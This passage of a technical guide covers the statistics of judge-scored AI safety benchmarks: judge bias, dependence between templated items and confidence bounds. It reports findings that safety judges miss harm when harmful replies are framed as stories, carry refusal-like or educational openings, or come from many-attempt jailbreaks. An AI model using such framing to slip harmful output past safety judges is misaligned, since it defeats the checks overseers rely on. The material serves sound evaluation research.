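Comparing prompts shows how consistent a judge is, but measuring its bias requires human labels on the same items. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. One judge is a classifier trained for HarmBench, and the other three are small general-purpose models given a short rubric.

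Gao reports precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the judge flags). Together with the number of harmful responses that each judge caught, these figures imply that people labelled 270 responses, or 45.3%, as harmful. The judged harm rate is the true rate times recall divided by precision, which gives the following biases:

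| Judge | Judged harm rate | Judge bias | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | +7.6 points | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | −9.1 points | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | −36.9 points | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | −42.3 points | 57% |

The half-width for 596 items is 5.6 points, so all four Hoeffding intervals miss the human harm rate. The two Qwen results are weak evidence about current judges because the models are small and old, and Gao didn't tune their prompts. The classifier is more instructive because its 90% agreement sounds good. Of its 59 errors, 52 were false alarms and seven were missed harm. An even split would have produced almost no bias at the same level of agreement, so an evaluator can't tell from a high agreement rate whether the interval contains the human harm rate.

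In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement on responses to jailbreak attacks. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, either directly or with one of several attacks. Some attacks added optimized text to the request, some used another model to rewrite it, and one made thousands of slightly altered attempts. A screening judge flagged seemingly harmful outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

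By that fairly inclusive standard, only 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) were harmful. The other 5,205 were false alarms by the screening judge. The paper reverses the percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless count.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was only a little above the 50% that guessing would give, and it depended on several things at once:

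- **Attack type.** For outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how well a judge called JailJudge ranked harmful outputs above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The result ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.
- **Tested model.** On plain requests without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge overall.
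- **Request.** Accuracy also varied between harm categories and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. Because the researchers picked those requests by their accuracy on the same data, new outputs would probably show a smaller gain.

Judges that score near chance in this audit would be more accurate on a normal benchmark. People labelled only outputs that one judge had already flagged, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose that 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, and that the screening judge flags the other 100, of which 22 are really harmful. A second judge that flags the same 100 is right about 922 responses, or 92%. On a sample of the flagged outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, its accuracy would be 50%. Its judged harm rate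 on the full benchmark would be 10% against a true rate of 2.2%, a bias of 7.8 points, so even a judge with 92% accuracy can have a bias larger than the half-width.

The audit also shows that different judges tend to fail on the same outputs. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate over the whole balanced set. For each of the three, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong, and to between 34% and 45% on outputs that exactly one other judge got right.

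Schwinn and colleagues take this as evidence that some outputs are hard for every judge. But a shared tendency to flag too much could produce a similar drop. If half the outputs were harmful and four judges each flagged 80% of them all at random, each judge would be right half the time. The outputs that three of them got wrong would nearly all be harmless, and the fourth would be right about only 21% of those. Under either explanation the judges share errors, which matters for panels of judges.

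The attack with thousands of attempts magnifies a judge's false alarms because it counts as successful if the judge flags any one of up to 10,000 responses. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. This is 63% when f is one in 10,000 and N is 10,000. The attack could therefore appear to work on most requests against a model that never gave a harmful answer, even if the judge is almost perfect on single responses. In one of the audit's comparisons, this attack had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

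### The style of the response

Judge bias can also change when the tested model writes the same content in a different style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges then scored every version. Their published rates of missed harm and false alarms give these judged harm rates, where the true rate is always 50%:

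| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

Stories shifted three of the four judges by more than 6.8 points, and the HarmBench classifier went from overstating harm by 5 points to understating it by 11. Lists had little effect on most judges. With only 100 items, the smaller differences in the table come from a handful of verdicts, but the classifier's 16-point drop is a net change of 16 verdicts. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one model's plain answers and assume it holds for a model that often answers in fiction.

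The most quoted style result comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who reported that an apology can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. In that test, each judge compared a response with a copy that began with an apology. The correct answer was always a tie, so even a faint preference could decide nearly every comparison. In the more realistic test, which used responses from two different models, an apology moved win rates by 1 to 15 points. The order of the responses moved them by up to 29 points, and longer wording by at most 2 points. Both tests measured preferences between responses, so the numbers don't translate directly into harm rates.

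The judges in both 2025 studies are now old. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, mostly newer ones and including a simple keyword filter, and found that most of them resist added phrases of this kind. The experiment added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies, half harmful and half refusals. A refusal-like opening made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and an educational framing did the same to 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The same additions changed at most 0.4% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% of those from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety model from OpenAI.

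The errors were mostly systematic. Under the educational framing, Llama Guard 4 gave the wrong verdict three times out of three on 11.9% of the harmful replies, so scoring each reply repeatedly wouldn't have helped. When Zhou, Ye and colleagues changed the rubric, telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, the effect of the refusal-like opening fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Their panel included no frontier models, and the wider evidence remains mixed. RAND, a research institute, tested four judges on four benchmarks with its *Judge Reliability Harness* and found none reliable throughout.

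Such an error changes the judged harm rate more when harm is more common. The refusal-like opening lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for harmful replies by 18.7 points. If every harmful response in a benchmark began this way, the judged harm rate would fall by about 9 points if half the responses were harmful, but by only 0.9 points if 5% were. A Hoeffding interval for 400 items would easily cover the 0.9-point error, even though the judge would be missing almost a fifth of the harmful responses.

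At low harm rates, false alarms on harmless responses affect the mean more than missed harmful responses do. Additions that made refusals sound dangerous changed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts for any of the seven language-model judges. On a benchmark where nearly every response is a refusal, a change of that size would raise the judged harm rate by about 2 points. This increase is less than a third of the interval's half-width at 400 items, but about equal to it at 4,600.

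## How much independent information do items built from shared templates carry?

Shared templates make a confidence interval too narrow, because items from the same template partly repeat each other. This is a separate problem from judge bias, which shifts the interval. If each template produces ten items, and the scores of any two items from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 400 items measures the judged harm rate about as precisely as 210 independent items would.

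This matters only when the evaluator wants to generalise to prompts outside the benchmark.

### Why related items get similar scores

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, contains 10,709 culture-specific prompts derived from 1,452 underlying harms, so about seven prompts paraphrase each harm. Other benchmarks translate a request into several languages, put many requests into the same jailbreak, or collect several responses to one prompt.

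A model tends to react in the same way to items built from the same template. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) uses 300 prompts, each in its original form and six rewritten forms. Under one type of rewriting, Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful compliance fell from 12% to 0.3%, while Mistral 7B's rose from 91% to 98.7%. Adding more prompts rewritten in that way wouldn't show how the models respond to other wordings.

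The judge's errors also tend to repeat within a family. A template that asks for a story gives every response a similar style, and Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting responses as stories shifted the harm rates of most of their judges. Having the same judge rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 for such repeated ratings, on a test unrelated to safety. Ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

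### The design effect

Here the intra-cluster correlation ρ applies to two items in the same family, and the random draw they share is the template rather than the judge configuration. For scores of 0 or 1, let p be the overall judged harm rate and pₜ the judged harm rate for template t. If items are independent once we know their template, then

ρ = Var(pₜ) / (p(1 − p)).

At a judged harm rate of 14% and a correlation of 0.1, the rates for individual templates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

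Now take n items in independent families of m items each, with σ² again the variance of a single score. The variance of the mean follows as it did for a randomly drawn judge, except that each item now has a covariance of ρσ² with only the m − 1 others in its family:

Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 it is 1.9, so 400 items have an effective sample size of 400/1.9, or about 210. Larger families or stronger correlations reduce it much further:

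| Items per family | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 286 | 182 | 133 | 87 |
| 10 | 211 | 108 | 73 | 44 |
| 25 | 118 | 49 | 31 | 18 |

(Effective sample size of a 400-item benchmark.)

Adding items to existing templates increases the effective sample size only up to a limit. With 40 templates and ρ = 0.1, it can't exceed 40/0.1 = 400, even with thousands of items per template. A set of 400 unrelated prompts would also have an effective sample size of 400.

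When families differ in size, the family size in the formula should be averaged over items, which gives a larger number than averaging over families. For example, 400 items could also come from 20 families of two and ten families of 36. The mean family size is then about 13 when averaged over families and about 33 when averaged over items. With ρ = 0.1, the correct design effect is 4.2 and the effective sample size is 96, compared with 2.2 and 179 if the average over families is used.

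Some benchmarks combine every request with every jailbreak template, so each item belongs to two groups. With 50 requests and eight templates, an item shares its template with 49 others and its request with seven. If the correlation between items is 0.1 within both kinds of group, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1 = 6.6, and the 400 items carry about as much information as 61 independent ones. An evaluator who grouped them only by request would calculate 235. The intervals in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* come from resampling the 300 original prompts, each with all its responses. They reflect uncertainty about the choice of prompts but not of rewrites.

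The judge can make ρ higher or lower than it would be with human labels. Suppose that under every template, 5% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 90% of those. Under half of the templates it never flags a harmless response, and under the other half it flags 20% of them. The judged harm rates are then 4.5% and 23.5%, which average to the 14% of the running example. Human labels would have no correlation within families, but the judge's scores have a ρ of 0.075.

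Judge errors that are equally common under every template lower the correlation ρ between items that share a template. If the true harm rate is 0% under half of the templates and 10% under the rest, human labels have a ρ of 0.053. If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones under every template, its scores have a ρ of 0.013. An evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from the judge's own scores.

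Using the effective sample size of 210 instead of 400 in Hoeffding's formula widens the half-width from 6.8 to 9.4 points. The wider interval is a rough guide without guaranteed coverage, because the design effect describes only the variance, while Hoeffding's proof relies on full independence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a similar warning about using the effective sample size in binomial formulas.

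The substitution can be rough when a benchmark has no flagged responses. If the judged harm rate is 1%, 400 independent items have a 1.8% chance of producing no flags. Replacing 400 with 210 raises that chance to 12%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate. Under that model, the chance is 6% for families of ten with ρ = 0.1. By either calculation, a result with no flags is weaker evidence than the item count suggests.

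### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who knows which family each item belongs to can allow for dependence without estimating ρ separately. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model evaluations. With sᵢ for the score of item i and s̄ for the mean score, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same family. If two related items both score above the mean, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If items in a family are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error estimates the design effect.

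The method needs a reasonable number of families. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how the framing of a prompt affected harmful compliance, using 84 responses to each of 20 items. A standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, but resampling whole items gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because a few resamples with very little variation in harmful compliance distorted the 0.18 figure. Both numbers are hard to trust because there were so few items and harmful compliance was rare.

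Some benchmarks don't record which items are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers groups from embeddings, which are numerical representations of each prompt's meaning, and uses the number of groups as the effective sample size. This is cautious because a group carries as little information as one independent item only if its scores are perfectly correlated.

When several models answer the same prompts, a difficult prompt tends to affect all of them, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between their scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, applies no design effect to comparisons between models because that correction would go in the wrong direction. It does apply one to overall rates. Its 2,400 responses to 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so they carried only as much information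 as 407 independent responses.

### Measured correlations

Miller computed clustered standard errors for three benchmarks, none of which tests safety or uses a judge. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains the same 250 maths problems in each of ten languages. The clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H and 1.88 times on MGSM.

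*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 rules written by experts. It doesn't test safety or use a judge. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 44 office tasks in simulated email, chat and document services. Of those tasks, 24 test safety, for example by checking whether an agent leaks confidential data. A program rather than a judge model scores each trial by comparing the services' databases before and after.

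| Benchmark | What a group shares | Correlation | Scores | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Text passage | 0.54 | 9,622 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | Text passage | 0.09 | 3,498 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | Maths problem | 0.28 | 2,500 | about 710 |
| DiagnosticIQ | Maintenance rule | 0.90 (reported) | 5,180 | about 130 (reported) |
| ClawsBench | Task, run five times | 0.48 | 220 | about 75 |

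The correlations for DROP, RACE-H and MGSM are approximate because they are calculated from Miller's ratios, assuming all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

The reported correlation of 0.90 for DiagnosticIQ looks much too high. With that correlation, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, and its accuracy on individual rules would have a standard deviation of more than 40 points. De Silva and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 22 points. When they treat each rule as one observation, their intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

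De Silva and colleagues describe the larger correction as a looser bound. More likely, 0.90 measures the reliability of a rule's average over its roughly 44 questions, which would be about 0.9 if the correlation between individual questions were 0.2. At that correlation, the benchmark's effective sample size is still only about a tenth of its nominal sample size.

The ClawsBench correlation of 0.48 comes from a pilot that ran one small model 30 times on each of 40 tasks. At that correlation, the 1,200 trials carried about as much information as 80 independent ones, and five runs per task would have carried about as much as 68.

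Dependence this strong can make even a Hoeffding interval too narrow. With the full set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 took an unsafe action in 23% of safety trials. Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks and obtained a 95% interval of 8% to 40%. Hoeffding's formula would give roughly 11% to 35% if the 120 trials, five for each of the 24 safety tasks, were treated as independent.

### Judge-scored safety benchmarks

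No one seems to have published an estimate of ρ within template families on a judge-scored safety benchmark. The closest evidence comes from repeated responses to the same prompt.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, with a larger Llama model as judge. The judge classified 83.1% of the responses as refusals, and 68% of prompts received the same classification all 20 times. If the responses had been independent, about 2.5% of prompts would have drawn 20 refusals.

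These figures set a lower limit on ρ for a score that separates refusals from other responses. The score's total variance is 0.831 × 0.169, or 0.14. The 68% of prompts with consistent results have no within-prompt variance, and the other 32% can raise the average within-prompt variance to at most about 0.084. At least 40% of the total variance is therefore between prompts, so ρ is at least about 0.4 and the 17,520 responses are worth at most about 2,000 independent ones.

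That result comes from one small model, and two different prompts from the same template should be less alike than two responses to one prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a lower correlation in an audit of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The audit put 350 prompts to eight versions of Gemini under three guardrail conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which reduced the 8,830 responses to an effective sample size of 1,716. The published intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. Most pairs of responses came from different model versions or guardrail conditions, so 0.171 may understate the correlation for a single model.

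*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses judge scores from the AILuminate safety benchmark for 141 responses by four models to 36 prompts. It treats each response as a separate item, so it does not estimate the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

Clustering doesn't always change the result. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges react to changes in their prompts, drew many of its items from shared documents or topics. Resampling whole documents and topics instead of individual items left all its conclusions unchanged. The main result in *CuRSE-Bench* is a paired score difference measured on each culture-specific prompt, and its average fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when the analysis averaged related prompts first. Both tests concerned large or paired differences, and conclusions about these can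 hold despite a loss of precision that would matter for a harm rate close to a safety threshold.

An evaluator with no estimate of ρ can use the range in Miller's examples to judge roughly how much the correlation could matter. A benchmark with 400 items in families of ten would be worth about 220 independent items at a correlation of 0.09 and about 70 at 0.54. An evaluator who has kept the individual scores and a record of which template produced each item can estimate ρ without new data.

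### Counting prompts or responses

Before calculating any interval, the evaluator has to decide what counts as one observation. Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in the card that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, APIsec, but readers can check the arithmetic.

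With prompts as the unit, the rate is 1.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for independent yes-or-no results, runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, and the Hoeffding half-width is 7.5 points. Using the 1,640 responses as the unit would give a rate of 0.24% and a half-width of 3.4 points. The rate would be wrong because its numerator, 4, counts prompts rather than responses, and the half-width would be wrong because the five responses to each prompt are not independent.

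Kaur argues that a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive individual responses, and that this rate can't be calculated exactly from the published counts. But if the card counted a prompt when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. To get an interval for the per-response rate, Anthropic could average the five scores for each prompt and use n = 328, provided the prompts are independent.

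The same issue arises when a human tester or an AI system adapts its attacks as it goes. If a tester sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur would count them as one trial. An independent repetition would have to start over with a new tester or random seed and no shared information.

Kaur proposes that developers publish the number of responses per prompt, the intra-cluster correlation and the effective sample size with each result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found none that reported how the scores depended on each other.

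## Which versions of Hoeffding's inequality survive dependence?

An effective sample size measures how much dependence reduces precision, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. A guarantee requires an inequality proved for dependent scores. Hoeffding's 1963 paper already covered some dependent sums, and Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, extended its method to many others. These inequalities replace independence with a weaker assumption, but they usually give a much wider interval. Unless stated otherwise, the examples here use 400 scores between 0 and 1 at 95% confidence. If those scores were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a half-width of 6.8 points.

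### Independent families with any dependence inside them

Suppose the 400 items come from 40 templates with ten items each, and the evaluator drew the templates independently. Within a family, the scores may depend on each other in any way at all. The evaluator adds up the scores in each family, which gives 40 independent sums, each between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality allows terms with different ranges, so it applies to these sums directly. If family k has mₖ items, the result for the overall mean is

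P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2n²t² / Σmₖ²),

and the half-width is

t = √( ln(2/δ) × Σmₖ² / (2n²) ).

For 40 families of ten, Σmₖ² is 40 × 100 = 4,000. The half-width is √(3.69 × 4,000 / 320,000) = 0.215, or 21.5 percentage points. This is the same half-width that 40 independent scores would give. An observed harm rate of 15% would have an interval from 0% to 36.5%.

The interval has to be this wide because the formula allows for any dependence within families. If every family consisted of ten copies of one score, the benchmark would in effect contain only 40 scores. Writing more prompts for the same templates therefore doesn't narrow the interval. A half-width of 10 points requires 185 templates, and 6.8 points requires 400.

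Unequal family sizes widen the interval. With 20 families of two and ten families of 36, Σmₖ² is 13,040 and the half-width is 38.8 points, about the same as with 12 families of equal size. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a paper on multi-step reasoning, calls this kind of count a "Hoeffding effective sample size". Its formula implies that the count is largest when all families have the same size. An evaluator could give every family equal weight, which reduces the half-width to 24.8 points. But the interval would then be for the average harm rate across templates rather than across items, and the two differ if large families draw harmful responses more often than small ones.

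ClawsBench, the office-task benchmark, has 24 safety tasks with five trials each. Treating each task as a family widens the Hoeffding interval's half-width to 27.7 points, so the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 23% rate of unsafe actions would run from 0% to about 51%. Resampling whole tasks gave 8% to 40%. The resampled interval is narrower because it uses the observed variation between tasks, but with only 24 tasks its coverage is approximate.

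### Groups that overlap

Family sums are no longer independent if the families share something. Suppose a benchmark puts each of 40 harmful behaviours into each of ten jailbreak templates. Every score shares its behaviour with nine others and its template with 39. Whether the items are grouped by behaviour or by template, the families still share the other factor.

Janson's inequality handles dependence between scores with a dependency graph. The graph has a dot for each score and a line between any two scores that may depend on each other. It is valid if each score is independent of all the scores it has no line to, taken together and not just one at a time.

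If we colour the dots so that no two connected dots have the same colour, the scores of any one colour are independent. The smallest number of colours that works is the graph's chromatic number. The fractional chromatic number, written χ*, can be slightly smaller because it allows a score to belong partly to several groups, as long as its shares add up to 1. Five scores in a ring, where only neighbours depend on each other, require three colours. But each score is in two of the ring's five pairs of non-neighbours, so giving each pair a weight of one half covers every score exactly once, for a total weight of χ* = 2.5.

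For n scores between 0 and 1, Janson proved that

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt² / χ*),

so the half-width is √χ* times the usual one. The proof is easiest to follow for 40 families of ten, where χ* is 10.

1. Split the scores into ten groups, with the first item of every family in the first group, the second item of every family in the second, and so on. Each group has 40 independent scores, and the overall mean is the average of the ten group means.

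2. Apply Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The exponential moment of the overall mean is therefore no larger than the average of the ten groups' exponential moments. This holds however the groups depend on each other.

3. Bound each group's exponential moment with Hoeffding's original argument, which is valid because the scores within a group are independent.

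4. Finish with Markov's inequality, as in the original proof.

The mean of all 400 scores therefore has the same guarantee as the mean of one group of 40, again 21.5 points. A cruder method applies Hoeffding's inequality to each group separately and adds up the ten error probabilities. It gives 27.4 points here, although Janson considers the difference between the methods usually negligible.

Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2018), in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*, prove the same result by repairing the one step of Hoeffding's proof that uses independence. For independent scores, the expected value of the product of the factors exp(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)) equals the product of their expected values. For families of ten, it is at most the product of the terms

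( E[exp(10λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ))] )^(1/10).

Hoeffding's lemma limits each term to exp(10λ²/8), where the independent case has exp(λ²/8). The extra 10 is χ*.

In the benchmark with 40 behaviours and ten templates, a group of independent scores can use each template only once, so it has at most ten members. Covering all 400 scores therefore takes at least 40 groups. Forty are enough, because the first group can pair the ten templates with behaviours 1 to 10, the second with behaviours 2 to 11, and so on, returning to behaviour 1 after behaviour 40. So χ* is 40 and the half-width is 42.9 points, the same as for ten independent scores. Adding behaviours wouldn't narrow the interval, since the benchmark would still have only ten templates.

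This half-width applies when the evaluator wants to generalise to both new behaviours and new templates. If the ten templates are the only ones of interest, the behaviours form 40 independent families of ten and the half-width falls to 21.5 points. If the behaviours are fixed and the evaluator wants to generalise only to new templates, the templates form ten independent families of 40 and the half-width is still 42.9 points.

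For an irregular benchmark, χ* can be hard to calculate. Janson notes that χ* is never more than one plus the largest number of lines at any one dot, so an evaluator can use that number instead. In the crossed benchmark, that number is 49, which gives a half-width of 47.5 points.

Comparisons between responses also overlap. Suppose an evaluator measures how often a judge prefers the response it reads first by having it compare every pair among 29 independent responses. This produces 406 verdicts, but each response appears in 28 of them. Hoeffding's own bound for such averages, which Janson obtains as a special case, is the same as for 14 independent scores, half the number of responses rounded down. The half-width is 36.3 points.

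### The limits of a dependency graph

A dependency graph records which scores may be dependent but not how strongly. Janson warns that the method is therefore wasteful when the dependence is weak. A correlation of 0.01 within template families widens the interval as much as a correlation of 1.

Janson's bound also isn't always the tightest for a given graph. For the benchmark with families of sizes 2 and 36, χ* is the size of the largest family, and the half-width is 40.7 points, compared with 38.8 from family sums. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (Zhang, 2021) improves Janson's bound for some graphs. In one example, three of nine scores depend on each other and the other six are independent. Zhang's bound gives a half-width 13% smaller than Janson's, but treating the sum of the three dependent scores as one variable makes it 25% smaller. If the dependent groups don't overlap, an evaluator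 should use family sums.

Janson's bound is more useful when each score depends on only a few nearby scores. Suppose a judge scores each item in a separate call, but the prompt also shows the previous item for comparison. If the items are independent, each score depends only on its two neighbours, so two alternating colours are enough and the half-width is 9.6 points.

At the other extreme, every score may depend on every other, as when an evaluator draws one judge configuration at random for the whole benchmark. Then χ* equals n and the half-width is 136 points on a 100-point scale, so the bound still holds but excludes no possible score.

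A sharper inequality wouldn't help if the evaluator knows only the range of the scores. *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (Pelekis and Ramon, 2015) shows this with a construction. Suppose the expected score is 0.14. All 400 scores could equal 0.28 half the time and 0 the other half, so the observed mean would be either double the expected value or zero. The chance of doubling is one half, the most that Markov's inequality permits, however many scores there are.

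### Scores produced in sequence

Some evaluators save money by giving the judge many items in one context, so each verdict may depend on all the earlier ones. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* warns against counting calls within one such sequence as independent samples. However, one version of Hoeffding's inequality still gives the 6.8-point half-width for these scores.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows some forms of dependence between scores. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), Azuma generalised Hoeffding's result to this case. Let pᵢ be the conditional mean of score Xᵢ, meaning its expected value given everything that happened before the judge scored it. The difference Xᵢ − pᵢ then has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier scores were.

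The proof takes the product of the factors exp(λ(Xᵢ − pᵢ)) and removes them one at a time, starting from the end. Given the first 399 scores, only the last factor is still random, and Hoeffding's lemma limits its expected value to exp(λ²/8). What remains is the same product with 399 factors. Repeating the step 400 times gives exp(400λ²/8), the same limit as for independent scores. With p̄ for the average of the conditional means, the result is

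P(|X̄ − p̄| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

*Quantum Key Distribution Beyond Stationary Channels* (2026) uses the same inequality for yes-or-no outcomes in physics.

Since pᵢ depends on the earlier scores, the limits of Xᵢ − pᵢ change from item to item, but they are always exactly 1 apart. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) proves a version of the inequality that allows the limits to change. In an example, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) lets the difference lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which is also valid but doubles the half-width for 400 scores to 13.6 points.

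The drawback is that the interval covers p̄, which is random. Suppose a judge reads 400 items in one context, and its first verdict affects the later ones. The first item is borderline, and the judge flags it half the time. It then flags each later item with probability 24% if it flagged the first, and 4% if it did not. The mean score averages about 14% over many runs, but in any one run p̄ is about 24% or about 4%. The interval therefore contains p̄ in at least 95% of runs, but contains 14% in only about 3% of them.

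The same argument applies to template families, but it is even less informative there. Suppose there are 40 families of ten identical scores, with a 14% chance that the judge flags a given family. The first score in each family has a conditional mean of 14%. The other nine have a conditional mean of 0 or 1, because the first score determines them. So p̄ is nine tenths of the observed mean plus one tenth of 14%, and an interval around the observed mean is almost certain to contain p̄. But the same interval contains the population rate of 14% in only about 83% of repetitions.

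An average of conditional means is useful when the question is about one particular run. In *Certifying quantum states without independence assumptions* (2026), the confidence bounds compare each measurement with the expected value for that round, so they don't require independent rounds. In safety testing, a tester might similarly adapt each attack to the previous reply. The interval then covers the average success probability of the attacks this tester sent, with each probability conditional on the earlier replies, but it doesn't show how another tester would have done.

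To estimate the average over fresh contexts, an evaluator can treat each context as a family. Forty separate contexts with ten independent items each give a half-width of 21.5 points. If all 400 items share one context, there is only one family, and the interval is useless.

### Why the effective sample size doesn't belong in Hoeffding's formula

For 40 families of ten with ρ = 0.1, putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 9.4 points. No theorem supports this substitution, and it can fail.

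Take 1,000 scores. With probability 0.95, they are independent tosses of a fair coin. With probability 0.05, all of them copy a single toss. Each score has an expected value of 0.5, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.05. The effective sample size is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 19.6.

Hoeffding's formula then gives a 99% half-width of 36.7 points. But whenever the scores copy one toss, the mean is 0 or 1, which is 50 points from the expected value. The 99% interval therefore misses the expected value 5% of the time, five times as often as it should. At 99.9%, the half-width is 44 points and the interval still misses 5% of the time.

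The substitution fails because the same variance of the mean can come from frequent small errors or rare large ones. Here the rare runs with copied scores account for 98% of the variance. Hoeffding's proof needs a bound on the exponential moment, which gives large errors far more weight than the variance does. The problem is easy to overlook at 95% confidence, because the interval has a half-width of 30.7 points and misses 5% of the time, which is exactly the allowed rate.

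Something similar could happen in a real evaluation if a scoring script occasionally failed and recorded the same default verdict for every item. Independence between families rules out such a shared failure. For 40 families of ten with ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean is at most 3.4 points. A half-width of 9.4 points is probably wide enough if the mean is roughly normally distributed.

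The effective sample size is no more reliable for calculating the chance of no flags. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that this chance can shrink to zero for one set of scores but not for another with the same mean and correlation. Suppose 400 harm scores share one randomly drawn harm rate, and their mean and correlation are both 0.1. If the harm rate follows a beta distribution, the chance of no flags is about 3%. If it is either zero or 19%, the chance is about 47%. The effective sample size gives 36% in both cases.

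### Using a known limit on the correlation

Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance, so an evaluator who has a reliable upper limit on ρ can use it without further assumptions about the shape of the errors. The variance of a single score between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. With families of m items and no correlation between families, the half-width is

t = √( (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (4nδ) ).

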